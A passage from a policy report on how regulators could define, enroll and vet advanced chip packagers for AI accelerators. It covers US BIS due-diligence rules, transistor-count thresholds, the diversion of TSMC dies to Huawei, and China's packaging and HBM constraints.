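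Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which is already on sale, has 96 GB of GDDR memory on the circuit board around a single large processor. The processor needs only flip-chip packaging, which dozens of plants may be able to do.

Other designs put the memory on the logic die. Groq's first-generation LPU, a chip for running language models, has about 230 MB of on-chip memory and no HBM. One chip can hold only a small part of a large model, so operators link hundreds of them. Cerebras keeps nearly the whole wafer as one processor, the WSE-3, with 44 GB of memory on the silicon. Cerebras doesn't cut that wafer into separate dies or join it to HBM, so a rule that described packaging by its usual steps might not cover the WSE-3.

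These chips are less of a problem for a rule about training the largest models, because companies still rely mostly on HBM accelerators for that. They matter more if the rule is meant to cover all large-scale AI computing, including running finished models.

### Choosing a threshold

A regulator could define covered packages by process, HBM, transistor count or computing performance. The table applies each test to six products, using the makers' published specifications. For performance, it uses the threshold the US set for export controls in 2023, a score of 4,800. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used.

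| Product | CoWoS-class process | HBM | Over 50 billion transistors | Over the US performance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Groq LPU, first generation | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia Vera (server CPU) | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Apple M3 Max (laptop chip) | No | No | Yes | No |

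**Process.** A packager always knows which process it is using, but this test catches many chips that are not accelerators. Morgan Stanley forecasts cited in 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？* include 5.75 million of Nvidia's Vera CPUs, which use one version of CoWoS, while DIGITIMES expects Nvidia to ship 9.1 million accelerators in 2027. Some of Nvidia's network switch chips use another version of CoWoS. A list of process names would also go out of date quickly. For example, TrendForce reports that TSMC may be developing its own version of Intel's EMIB.

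The presence of **HBM** is the easiest test to check, because the stacks are visible before the package is closed and the packager has to account for costly memory. It separates most leading accelerators from CPUs and switch chips. The threshold should be a single stack rather than a minimum amount of memory, because HBM is in short supply and DIGITIMES reports that Nvidia is considering versions of its Rubin Ultra accelerator with less of it. The test misses every design in the previous section.

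A transistor-count test covers large processors whatever memory they use, but it also covers laptop chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that foundries and OSATs can verify the count by comparing information. It also warns that a customer could order dies just under a limit and have an OSAT combine them into a product that exceeds the performance threshold. The count therefore has to apply to the whole package. Two dies of 45 billion transistors each would fall under a limit of 50 billion per die, but a package containing both would have 90 billion.

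**Performance** comes closest to what policymakers care about, and it gives the right answer for all six products. The Groq chip scores about 6,000 with only 27 billion transistors, which fits the agency's finding that chips with fewer than 50 billion can exceed the performance threshold. But a packager can't determine a chip's performance by assembling it. The agency notes that contracts may stop a foundry from analyzing a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge even with the file. Final test could measure it, but the customer usually supplies the test program.

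The best compromise is probably to start with HBM, automatically covering any package that joins logic to at least one HBM stack, whatever process the packager used. The mandate would then have to enroll only the six non-Chinese companies, and it would cover a high share of the accelerators used for training.

A second stage could add packages without HBM that have more than 50 billion transistors, unless the designer certifies that they fall below the performance threshold. This would cover Nvidia's GDDR chips and exempt Apple's laptop chips after a short declaration. It would still miss the Groq chip. Lowering the limit to 25 billion would include that chip but require many more declarations for ordinary computers.

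The second stage could require foundries to send covered dies only to enrolled packagers, and let companies enroll when they want the work. A regulator would then not have to enroll every company that can do flip-chip packaging, and the total might be closer to the dozen capable companies on the US list than to all 24. But this only works for foundries that the rule can bind.

### The count in 2028

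New plants will probably increase the number of sites faster than the number of companies. By the end of 2028, the first phases of SPIL's Douliu plant, Amkor's Arizona campus and JCET's second Shanghai plant should be finished. TSMC will probably have added several buildings, and SJ may have opened one or both of its new plants. Li (2026) writes in *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project* that SJ's Shanghai plant is aimed at AI, data center and high-performance computing chips.

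| CoWoS-class packaging | Late 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies without Chinese firms | 6, of which 3 clearly in volume | 5 to 7 in volume |
| Companies with Chinese firms | 8, of which 4 clearly in volume | 7 to 11 in volume |
| Plants without Chinese firms | 18 to 24 | 21 to 32 |
| Plants with Chinese firms | 20 to 28 | 25 to 42 |

The 2028 figures assume that Intel and at least one of Samsung and Powertech reach clear volume production, and that one to three Chinese companies join SJ. Some announced plants will open late, and others may end up making different products. Plants can also open sooner than construction plans suggest. DIGITIMES's *Taiwan, US, and China OSAT strategies diverge* (2026) describes ASE buying existing facilities in Taiwan and Malaysia, which can save construction time.

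A regulator should review the list at least once a year. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), so a company with an empty cleanroom could order a packaging line just after one review and be close to production by the next. SEMI updates its database annually, so the regulator could compare the list with each new edition and ask about any plant that has added interposer work.

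Some changes shouldn't wait for the annual review. Enrolled companies should report a new line before it starts production and the sale of a plant before it closes. HBM makers could report their first shipment to any packager not on the list. The US list relies on requests for changes, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Approved integrated circuit designers list and approved "OSAT" companies list* (2025) gives the procedure. That is reasonable for a list companies want to join, but a company that wants to avoid a mandate has no reason to apply.

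## How the United States vets and lists approved packagers

The United States already has a procedure for deciding which packagers to trust, but it requires little of them beyond transistor counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, created it in a rule that took effect in January 2025. Before then, foundries depended heavily on what customers told them about a chip's performance, and some customers misled them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, by a former TSMC lawyer and a trade researcher, cites TSMC-made chips that reached Huawei despite the controls.

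BIS (2025) relies on the process node (the generation of manufacturing technology) and the number of transistors in the finished package, which are both easier to check than performance. The foundry always knows the node, and the foundry and packager can establish the transistor count together. That count is only as reliable as the company that reports it, so BIS also published a list of approved outsourced packagers (OSATs).

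### How a chip clears the presumption

The rule applies to logic chips made at the 16/14 nm node or a newer one, and to any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat. That covers nearly all current phone, computer and AI processors. A foundry or OSAT that exports such a chip, or transfers it to another company in the same country, must presume that the chip is a controlled data center chip. If it can't overcome the presumption, it must follow the license requirements for controlled chips. Under the 2025 rule those requirements applied worldwide, so they could affect even a delivery from TSMC to ASE within Taiwan. The presumption does not apply to other companies, such as server makers.

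The 2025 rule gave exporters three ways to overcome it:

- an approved or authorized designer provides a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip is below the performance limits;
- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and attests that the package is below a transistor limit;
- an approved OSAT packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

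BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek. Authorized designers are companies that BIS has not vetted. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or a country that BIS considers low-risk, have no parent company in a restricted country, and provide information for their foundry to pass on to BIS.

Packagers' attestations mattered most for customers that could be neither approved nor authorized, such as a Chinese company ordering a 7 nm car processor from TSMC. Under the 2025 rule, that company could still get the processor without a license if TSMC or an approved OSAT packaged it and attested that its transistor count was low enough.

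### Counting transistors

A package with HBM must have fewer than 30 billion transistors, whatever the year. The limit for packages without HBM rises over time, as the table shows. The last column gives the largest single die that would pass, assuming an illustrative density of 90 million transistors per mm².

| Year of export | Limit without HBM | Largest single die without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 333 mm² |
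| 2027 | 35 billion | 389 mm² |
| 2028 | Not stated, so apparently 30 billion | 333 mm² |
| 2029 onward | 40 billion | 444 mm² |

The missing year is probably an oversight. The same note contains a worse one, in the paragraph that restates the presumption. That paragraph applies the presumption to packages *below* the limits, while the explanation from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it to packages above them. BIS reprinted the note in February 2025 to correct a different mistake, but left both problems in place. Packagers can guess what BIS meant, but they should not have to when a mandate carries criminal or civil penalties.

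The company counts transistors by multiplying each die's area by the transistor density of the process that made it, then adding up the dies in the package. HBM and logic dies from older processes don't count. At 90 million transistors per mm², a 300 mm² die counts as 27 billion, so a package with one of these dies is under the 30 billion limit, while a package with two is over it at 54 billion.

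The density is the maximum number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter, so multiplying it by the die's area usually gives too high a transistor count. In a close case, the company can instead estimate the count by running design software on the chip's layout file. A packager can measure the die and count how many go into each package, but it has to get the density or the layout file from someone else. If a customer claimed that a 300 mm² die had 90 million transistors per mm² when it had 130 million, the packager would count 27 billion transistors instead of 39 billion. The foundry's records would show that the claim was false, so a packager should get the node from the foundry and not from the customer.

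A chip powerful enough to be controlled can also pass when its transistors are counted correctly. At 30 million transistors per mm², even a full-reticle die of 830 mm² is counted as having only 25 billion transistors, and Groq's first LPU would probably pass too. BIS considered it very unlikely that a package under the limit would be an advanced AI chip, which is a reasonable assumption for most designs but not all.

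### Leading accelerators don't need an approved packager

An approved OSAT can attest that a package is below the limit, but leading accelerators are far above it, so they reach packagers through a license exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. It lets exporters send controlled chips to private companies outside the restricted countries for production work. The packager doesn't have to be on the approved list, but it can't have its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. The 2025 rule added that an approved or authorized designer must have designed the chip. BIS kept this exception when it revised the rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

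Approved designers don't need an approved packager for their less powerful chips either, because their own datasheets are enough. AMD is an approved designer, so Tongfu should be able to package AMD's ordinary processors even though the company is Chinese and can't join the list.

The approved list mainly serves to clear chips from designers that the US government doesn't know well. It doesn't record how many accelerators TSMC, ASE or Amkor finish, or require a packager to install a security part, activate a chip or enter it in a registry. A packaging mandate would need records of the chips above the limit, and the packager's attestation is no use for those chips.

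### How BIS chose the first 24 companies

BIS did not wait for applications. It looked for companies that were already packaging or testing covered logic chips and had their headquarters outside the restricted countries. Together with the other export control agencies, it then vetted each one using public sources and other information available to the government. The factors included:

- the company's history with export licenses and its compliance record;
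- any damaging information, such as doubts about who owns it;
- its ability to prevent misuse and diversion;
- where it has its headquarters and main operations;
- how many chips it trades, and what kind.

BIS gave no weights, passing score or reasons for individual companies. It described a review of information and did not mention plant visits. It did promise to contact the listed companies afterward to make sure they kept complying.

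BIS selected companies that handled covered chips, whether or not they could count the dies. This was quick, and it put the largest non-Chinese packagers on the list from the first day, but it probably also explains why the list includes six companies that mostly do testing.

### Joining and leaving the list

Other companies have to apply. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 748* requires an applicant to submit:

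- its names and the physical addresses of all its sites;
- its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any ties to governments or militaries;
- the covered chips it expects to handle, with their performance and intended uses;
- a description of its record-keeping system;
- a signed promise to comply, which includes letting US officials conduct on-site reviews.

The strongest part of the application is the packager's agreement to on-site reviews. The original 24 packagers apparently did not have to file an application, so they may not have agreed to these reviews. A regulator copying this system should make the first companies sign the same agreement as later ones.

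The End-User Review Committee, made up of several US agencies, decides on applications. Under BIS's *§ 748.16 Approved integrated circuit designers list and approved “OSAT” companies list*, it can consider many of the same factors, whether an on-site review is needed before approval, and how well the applicant's home country controls exports. A rejected company faces no new license requirements and can apply again. BIS says it included this assurance so companies would not be afraid to apply.

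An approved company must promptly report any material change, request a revised listing if its name or control changes, and request removal if it can no longer comply. The government can also suspend or revoke a listing, fully or in part, and any committee member can propose this. A company that wants to leave can usually do so. That makes sense for a list that gives companies a commercial advantage, but under a mandate it would let a packager escape its duties by emailing a request for removal.

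### Why Chinese companies are ineligible

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China can't join the approved list, even if there is no evidence that they have lied. BIS explains that they risk "facing significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries to get restricted chips made. The ban also covers the Chinese-owned plants in Malaysia, South Korea and Singapore, because their ultimate parents are in China.

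The reasoning is persuasive for a system that depends on the packager's word. A Chinese packager might want to report honestly but be unable to refuse an official or its largest customer. But BIS applied this reasoning unevenly. A foundry can use its own count only if it packages the chip outside the restricted countries, while the 2025 text has no such condition for an approved OSAT. An OSAT from Taiwan or the US could therefore attest to chips it packaged in China, where local officials could put the same pressure on its staff.

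A list based on trust has to exclude companies that the government can't trust, but under a mandate, an excluded packager can keep packaging chips without any of the duties. Regulators could check Chinese packagers' records through inspections, if China allowed it, rather than accept the records as sufficient proof.

### Objections from chip companies

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents almost all of the US chip industry by revenue, asked BIS for several changes in March 2025. Most of these changes would save its members money, but some of its technical points are sound.

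The association's best argument concerns timing. When neither the foundry's own packaging nor the designer's status clears a chip, the foundry needs the OSAT's attestation before it ships the wafer. No finished package exists at that point, so the OSAT can attest only to a planned count. The association wanted BIS to drop the attestation when a foundry ships to an approved OSAT. For a mandate, it would be better to keep the planned count and require a second count after assembly. A mismatch would alert officials to a packager that received dies for single-die packages and put two in each.

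The association also argued that a company that only tests chips can't validate the transistor count, and that BIS should approve only designers and companies that do packaging. This argument is right for transistor counts, but not for a mandate to activate chips at final test.

Other requests would narrow the rule:

- **Small chips.** The association proposed exempting chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. A per-die exemption would let customers combine small dies into a large package, which is the gap that BIS was trying to close. As a fallback, the association suggested limiting the exemption to chips without HBM or similar capability, such as die-to-die connections.
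- **Prototypes.** Several customers often share one wafer to make small batches of test dies. The association suggested exempting up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per batch for each end user. A yearly cap would be safer, since a customer could order batch after batch.
- **Dummy transistors.** Designers add transistors that do nothing, to keep the wafer surface even during manufacturing. Leaving them out would give a fairer count, but someone would have to examine the layout file to decide which ones are dummies.
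- **Subsidiaries.** The rule does not specify whether approval extends to an approved company's subsidiaries. The association wanted it to cover all of them, or at least wanted the parent's attestation to be enough for plants in China.

The request about subsidiaries follows from the choice to list companies instead of plants. Amkor and ASE each run many plants in several countries, but the Bureau of Industry and Security lists each company on a single line with no addresses. If officials found false records at one ASE plant, they could partly revoke the approval, but the list has no plant entries to remove. Suspending all of ASE during a packaging shortage would hurt so many customers that the threat might not be credible.

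BIS already approves individual plants through its validated end-user program, which lets approved companies receive certain goods without a separate license for each shipment. It removed three Chinese facilities from the program at the end of 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Requests to join the OSAT list go through the same interagency process as requests to join this program, so listing packaging plants individually would not require a new institution.

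### Effects on Chinese designers and packagers

Chinese packagers seem to have lost some business because of the rule, though there are no good figures on how much. CSIS cites reports that foundries such as TSMC stopped shipping orders that would be packaged in China, even at plants owned by approved OSATs. If so, the foundries went further than the rule required. They had good reason to be cautious, because a foundry risks a large penalty if it ships a controlled chip by mistake but loses little by turning away one customer's packager.

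CSIS advised Chinese chip designers that use TSMC or similar foundries to switch to approved packagers from outside China, since the designers could not become approved or authorized themselves. The advice applied to ordinary processors as well as AI chips, because the presumption starts at 16/14 nm. A designer of car or network chips might have to leave JCET or Tongfu for ASE or Amkor even if its product was far below the performance threshold.

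The Chinese packagers stayed in the top ranks in 2025 despite any orders they lost. Most of their work involves chips that the rule doesn't cover, or dies from Chinese foundries that would not follow it. SJ's main business appears to be packaging such dies, so an American list of approved packagers gives its largest customer little reason to switch packagers.

CSIS also doubted that BIS had the staff to enforce both this rule and the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of worldwide chip controls issued the same week. BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, which removed much of that burden, but the due diligence rule stayed in force. Congress then gave BIS another $44 million for enforcement in fiscal year 2026. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS has asked for $215 million more in 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team and add specialized engineers. BIS would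 need such engineers to inspect packaging plants.

### What changed in 2026

Authorized designers originally had to apply for approved status by April 13, 2026 to keep their privileges longer. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to December 31, 2026, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. After that date, a designer that has applied keeps its authorized status for only 180 days from the day it applied. One that applies on the last day is covered until June 29, 2027, while one that applied in October 2026 could lose its status in April 2027. Slow processing by BIS is therefore a greater risk for early applicants. BIS expects the extension to lead to about 20 more approved designers.

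The second change affects packagers directly. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for chips from designers in places that need a license for advanced AI chips, including China and, under the same rule, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster, the change applies to designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

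According to ETNews, the change sharply cuts the "fast track" that approved OSATs had provided for designers in third countries. The outlet reports that the aim is to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies, and warns that Samsung's foundry and Korean OSATs could lose business. The Chinese car-chip designer in the earlier example can therefore probably no longer rely on an approved OSAT's count, and the advice in CSIS's paper is out of date.

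BIS says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the change gives the government oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced chip production elsewhere. It does not accuse the packagers of reporting false transistor counts. An honest packager can report the right count without knowing that its customer is a front for someone else, so vetting packagers could not have fixed this problem.

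The November rule also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide license requirement. A presumed chip probably no longer needs a license to be delivered within Taiwan or South Korea, unless the recipient is restricted. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and details could still change.

### Vetting packagers under a stronger mandate

BIS's procedure is a good starting point, but a mandate that relied on packagers for accelerator records would need tougher checks. BIS estimated that the January 2025 rule would lead to 1,704 more submissions connected with license exceptions, taking 385 hours in total. That is about 14 minutes each, which is enough to fill in a form but not to trace a batch of dies through a factory. A regulator could vet packagers in these steps:

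1. **Find the companies.** The regulator should look for packagers itself, as BIS did for its first list, and enroll those that do covered work whether or not they want to join.
2. **Check owners and customers.** The regulator should trace each company to its ultimate parent and ask about state and military ties. The packager should also vet whoever orders the work. BIS's questionnaire for foundries could be reused almost unchanged: it covers signs of a front company such as a missing website, an order too large for the buyer, an unusually high price or a freight forwarder as the final destination.
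3. **Visit each plant before enrolling it.** Inspectors should pick finished packages at random and trace them back to the wafers and HBM stacks, then do the same with scrapped parts. If a plant can't produce these records, it isn't ready to attest to anything.
4. **List plants and the work they may do.** An entry might allow one plant to join logic to HBM and another only to run final tests. Approval should expire after a fixed period, so that a plant has to pass another inspection to stay on the list.
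5. **Require planned and actual counts.** The packager should state what it will build before it receives the dies, report what it built, and explain the difference. These reports should cover packages above the performance threshold, which the present attestation leaves out.
6. **Control how plants leave.** A packager should be able to leave only after it stops covered work and accounts for the dies it still holds. If the regulator suspends a plant, it should decide at once whether the plant can finish its current batches or must send the dies elsewhere.
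7. **Set penalties that matter.** In February 2026 Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments, the legal maximum of twice the transaction value. If officials counted only a packager's fee as the transaction, the maximum could be small compared with the price of the accelerators. A mandate should base the penalty on the value of the finished chips.

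Plant visits would take the most time. One team would need about a year to cover the non-Chinese companies' CoWoS-class plants. In the meantime, the regulator could provisionally approve TSMC, ASE and Amkor if they agreed to inspections on the first day.

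## Whether the route through Chinese packagers can be closed

How far a rule can close this route depends on which foundry made the logic die. A foundry outside China, such as TSMC or Samsung, can refuse to ship dies to a packager that isn't enrolled. But a die from SMIC can go to a packager such as SJ without leaving China, and no foreign official has authority over the delivery. Below, "foreign dies" are those made by foundries outside China, and "Chinese dies" are those made by SMIC or another Chinese foundry.

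The US and its allies can mostly close the route for foreign dies, and they have tightened restrictions on it considerably since 2024. For Chinese dies, they can only limit the number of accelerators by withholding memory and tools, unless China agrees to enroll its own packagers.

Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, uses both kinds. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, judging mainly by where the company can get memory for them.

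| Ascend model | Units in 2026 | Main source of logic dies | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 430,000 | Many reportedly from TSMC | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 |
| 950PR | 750,000 | SMIC | Slower memory without HBM, probably Chinese |
| 950DT | 240,000 | SMIC | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | SMIC | Smuggled HBM |

By this estimate, about 70% of the accelerators rely mainly on Chinese dies. The mix is uncertain, and the smuggling figures are close to guesswork, but the total matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report.

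### The TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators

US export controls bar TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei, but TSMC made many Ascend dies for another customer that ended up with Huawei. The research firm TechInsights and TSMC uncovered this in 2024. TSMC then stopped the shipments and began an internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post identified the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose TSMC-made die matched one in Huawei's Ascend 910B.

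The physical evidence is strong. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights later took apart several samples of the newer 910C and found more TSMC dies, along with older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

The quantities are less certain. Government officials told the think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (2025) cites analysts who put the number of matching dies at nearly 3 million. Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million, which works out to $170 to $250 per die.

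Huawei's production gives a rough check on these figures. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 300,000 of the 910B and 610,000 of the 910C in late 2024 and 2025, before it made the 430,000 accelerators in the table. The 910B has one logic die and the 910C has two, so all of these accelerators together contain about 2.4 million dies. If packagers lost 20% of the dies, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei needed about 3 million. SMIC made some of them, so either reported quantity of dies obtained through one customer is possible. Either quantity could have supplied most of Huawei's output for about two years.

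TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, according to Reuters. US rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion penalty fits the estimate of $500 million in wafers. Neither TSMC nor the Commerce Department appears to have announced a settlement.

BIS introduced its due diligence rule in January 2025, after this case came to light. A mandate that covered only packagers outside China would not have recorded the diverted dies that Huawei had packaged in China, and the foundry was the last company outside China that could have stopped those dies.

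### Measures against the route

Governments have five main ways to act on the route, and only Chinese participation would put Chinese dies under the mandate itself.

| Measure | Effect on foreign dies | Effect on Chinese dies | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on die shipments | Can keep them from unenrolled packagers | None | Licenses and customer checks apply, but foundries may use packagers outside any mandate |
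| Controls on tools and materials | Limit packaging in China | Limit output | HBM needs a license, most bonding tools do not |
| Entity List restrictions | Limit packaging by listed companies | Raise costs and slow new lines | In force for SJ and others |
| Pressure on Chinese-owned plants abroad | Can keep accelerator work out of them | Almost none | Advanced AI chips need a license |
| Chinese participation | Would cover them | Would cover them | No agreement |

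### Conditions on die shipments

The November 2026 change to the due diligence rule has already affected what TSMC will make. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) carries a Reuters report, citing two unnamed people, that TSMC called a halt to affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer gets a US license. These customers can generally still order 28 nm and 40 nm chips, as long as the chips don't use HBM or need advanced packaging.

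TSMC has also begun to examine customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes more closely, even when the order comes from a company in Taiwan, the US or Europe. TSMC has publicly confirmed only that it will comply with the new rule.

The check on packaging providers is close to what a mandate needs, but a mandate would go further by letting foundries release covered dies only to enrolled packagers. The US could probably impose this on foreign foundries through its foreign direct product rules, which extend export controls to some goods made abroad with US technology. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips when it withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

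The same reasoning might apply in principle to dies that SMIC makes with American tools, but US officials cannot stop a delivery from Shanghai to a packager in Jiangyin.

Stricter conditions could also push Chinese AI chip designers to SMIC, whose dies a foreign mandate can't cover. One source told Reuters that some of these designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process before November 19. If they now move to SMIC, they will have to compete with Huawei for wafers, so China will probably make fewer accelerators in total, but a larger share of them will use SMIC dies.

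The foundries' leverage should last through the decade. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to fit about twice as many transistors into a given area as SMIC's until at least 2030, so Chinese designers will keep wanting foreign dies. A condition on shipments can't affect dies already in China, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026.

### Controls on packaging tools

Chinese packagers need tools to package both Chinese and foreign dies, so controls on those tools affect both. The current controls have large gaps. In December 2024, BIS imposed new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The new controls cover some software for designing multi-chip packages, but most of the equipment they cover is for making wafers.

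Epoch AI lists eight steps in hybrid bonding, the process that joins stacked dies copper to copper. Export controls don't cover the tools for five of the steps, including the bonders. They fully cover only the tools that fill the vertical connections with metal. The controls cover Lam Research's machines for etching the holes for these connections, but not Tokyo Electron's. The products SJ makes in volume use solder bumps instead of hybrid bonding, but silicon interposers need some of the same etching, filling and thinning tools.

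Chinese buyers seem to be getting the uncontrolled tools without much trouble. Besi, the leading maker of machines that place single dies by hybrid bonding, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI treats this as a noisy signal because buyers may be stocking up in case of new controls, and some of the machines may be for memory.

A tighter control would need help from the Netherlands, Austria and Japan, where Besi, EV Group and Disco are based. Its main effect would come later, because packagers can keep using the machines they already own. Huawei plans to stack logic dies by hybrid bonding, but not in an Ascend accelerator before 2030. Epoch AI points out that China can already buy most of what it needs for two layers, while the controlled tools matter more for improving yield and adding a third layer.

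Chinese substitutes may arrive before then. The toolmaker Naura introduced a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that China's largest equipment makers are buying their way into the field. A new bonder usually takes years to match the yields of an established one, so a control imposed now might hold back the most advanced work until about 2030, though it would have little effect on the packages SJ makes today.

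### The Entity List

Since December 2024, some entries on the US Entity List have carried a footnote 5 label, which extends the license requirement to many foreign-made tools. According to Cleary Gottlieb, BIS's guidance in effect treats any foreign tool containing a chip as a possible product of US technology. But the requirement exempts many exports by companies in certain partner countries, so whether those companies can ship the tools still depends heavily on their own countries' rules.

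The stricter controls also apply to unlisted companies at Chinese plants that produce advanced logic or memory chips. A plant that only packages such chips may not count as producing them, so a regulator that wanted to use this power should first settle whether it does.

SJ's rapid growth since it was listed suggests that a listing alone does not stop a Chinese packager, though the company might have grown faster without it, and nobody has measured the difference. The threat of a listing should deter JCET and Tongfu more than SJ because they have more foreign business to lose, but SJ probably packages more Chinese accelerators than either.

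A listing could even make enrollment harder. A company that has lost easy access to US suppliers has little reason to open its records under a US-backed mandate. Governments might achieve more by offering to ease the restrictions once a packager passes inspections, although China would have to allow the inspections.

### Chinese-owned plants abroad

On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters need a license to sell advanced AI chips to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever the company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether the rules had ever allowed such sales. The exception that lets packagers work on controlled chips also excludes companies with Chinese parents. A leading foreign accelerator should therefore not pass through JCET's plants in South Korea or Singapore, or Tongfu's in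 Penang, without a license.

Host governments could go further and make enrollment a condition of a plant's operating permit. This would bring the plants under the mandate before they install CoWoS-class lines and prevent foreign dies from being sent there to avoid it. The requirement would last only as long as the host government was willing to risk a dispute with Beijing. It would have almost no effect on Chinese dies, because SMIC's customers can have them packaged in China.

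### How packaging makes up for weaker fabrication

Some observers doubt that packaging controls can do much. Asia Times describes China's packaging industry as "relatively immune" to US technology blocks because it already has a large market share and sophisticated technology. Epoch AI also calls packaging a strength for China, citing the decades of experience that JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have in outsourced work, and the memory maker YMTC's existing use of hybrid bonding in its flash chips.

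Good packaging also helps Chinese designers get more usable chips from SMIC. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggests that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes. Huawei has already moved to smaller dies. Its 910C used two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and its 950 uses two of about 400 mm².

The effect is easy to estimate if defects fall randomly across a wafer. The share of working dies, Y, then depends on the die's area, A, and the number of defects per unit of area, D:

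Y = e^(−DA)

Epoch AI supposes, for illustration, that 70% of dies work for a 137 mm² phone chip. The same defect density would give a yield of about 18% at 665 mm² and 35% at 400 mm². A wafer holds about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones, by the formula used earlier for interposers. That leaves 14 good large dies or 50 good small ones, enough for 7 or 25 accelerators at two dies each. The new accelerator has 40% less logic area, but SMIC could supply more than three times as many from each wafer.

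SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so the real numbers will differ. But as a designer divides its logic among more small dies, low foundry yields hurt it less and it depends more on its packager.

### What limits Chinese output in 2026

Memory is the tightest limit at the end of 2026. Epoch AI names HBM as the binding constraint on Huawei's production, and recent reports support this:

- In September, Huawei admitted at its annual conference that supply could not keep up, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.
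- On November 25, Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping HBM from an unnamed source.
- In early December, Huawei told prospective customers for its Ascend 960DT to find their own HBM, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*.

The request to customers is the most revealing because it suggests that Huawei expects to have the logic dies and packaging capacity but lacks the memory to go with them.

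Downing's report also casts some doubt on Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese HBM will supply 240,000 accelerators in 2026. At four stacks each, they would need almost a million stacks, which is hard to reconcile with a lack of volume production. Huawei planned the 950DT for the fourth quarter, so some of those accelerators may slip into 2027.

US controls explain much of the shortage. Since December 2024, exporters have needed a license to send China any HBM with a bandwidth density above 2 GB per second per square millimeter. BIS says every type then in production exceeded this limit. Chinese companies prepared by buying about 13 million stacks in late 2024, mostly for Huawei by Epoch AI's estimate. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) reported a CSIS finding that Huawei's stock could last more than a year. Epoch AI expects that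 stock to run out in 2026, so the control is only now taking full effect.

Packaging is almost as tight a limit. The two Ascend models with HBM total 750,000 units in 2026. China's estimated capacity of around a million packages a year is probably enough for those, but Cambricon, Hygon and other designers need packaging too.

*China's AI chips hit three walls* (Li, 2026) describes Chinese competition as moving beyond the process node to memory, packaging and the links between chips. The evidence from Huawei fits this, since SMIC's process limits how powerful each accelerator can be and HBM limits how many Huawei can make.

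### How long the HBM limit could last

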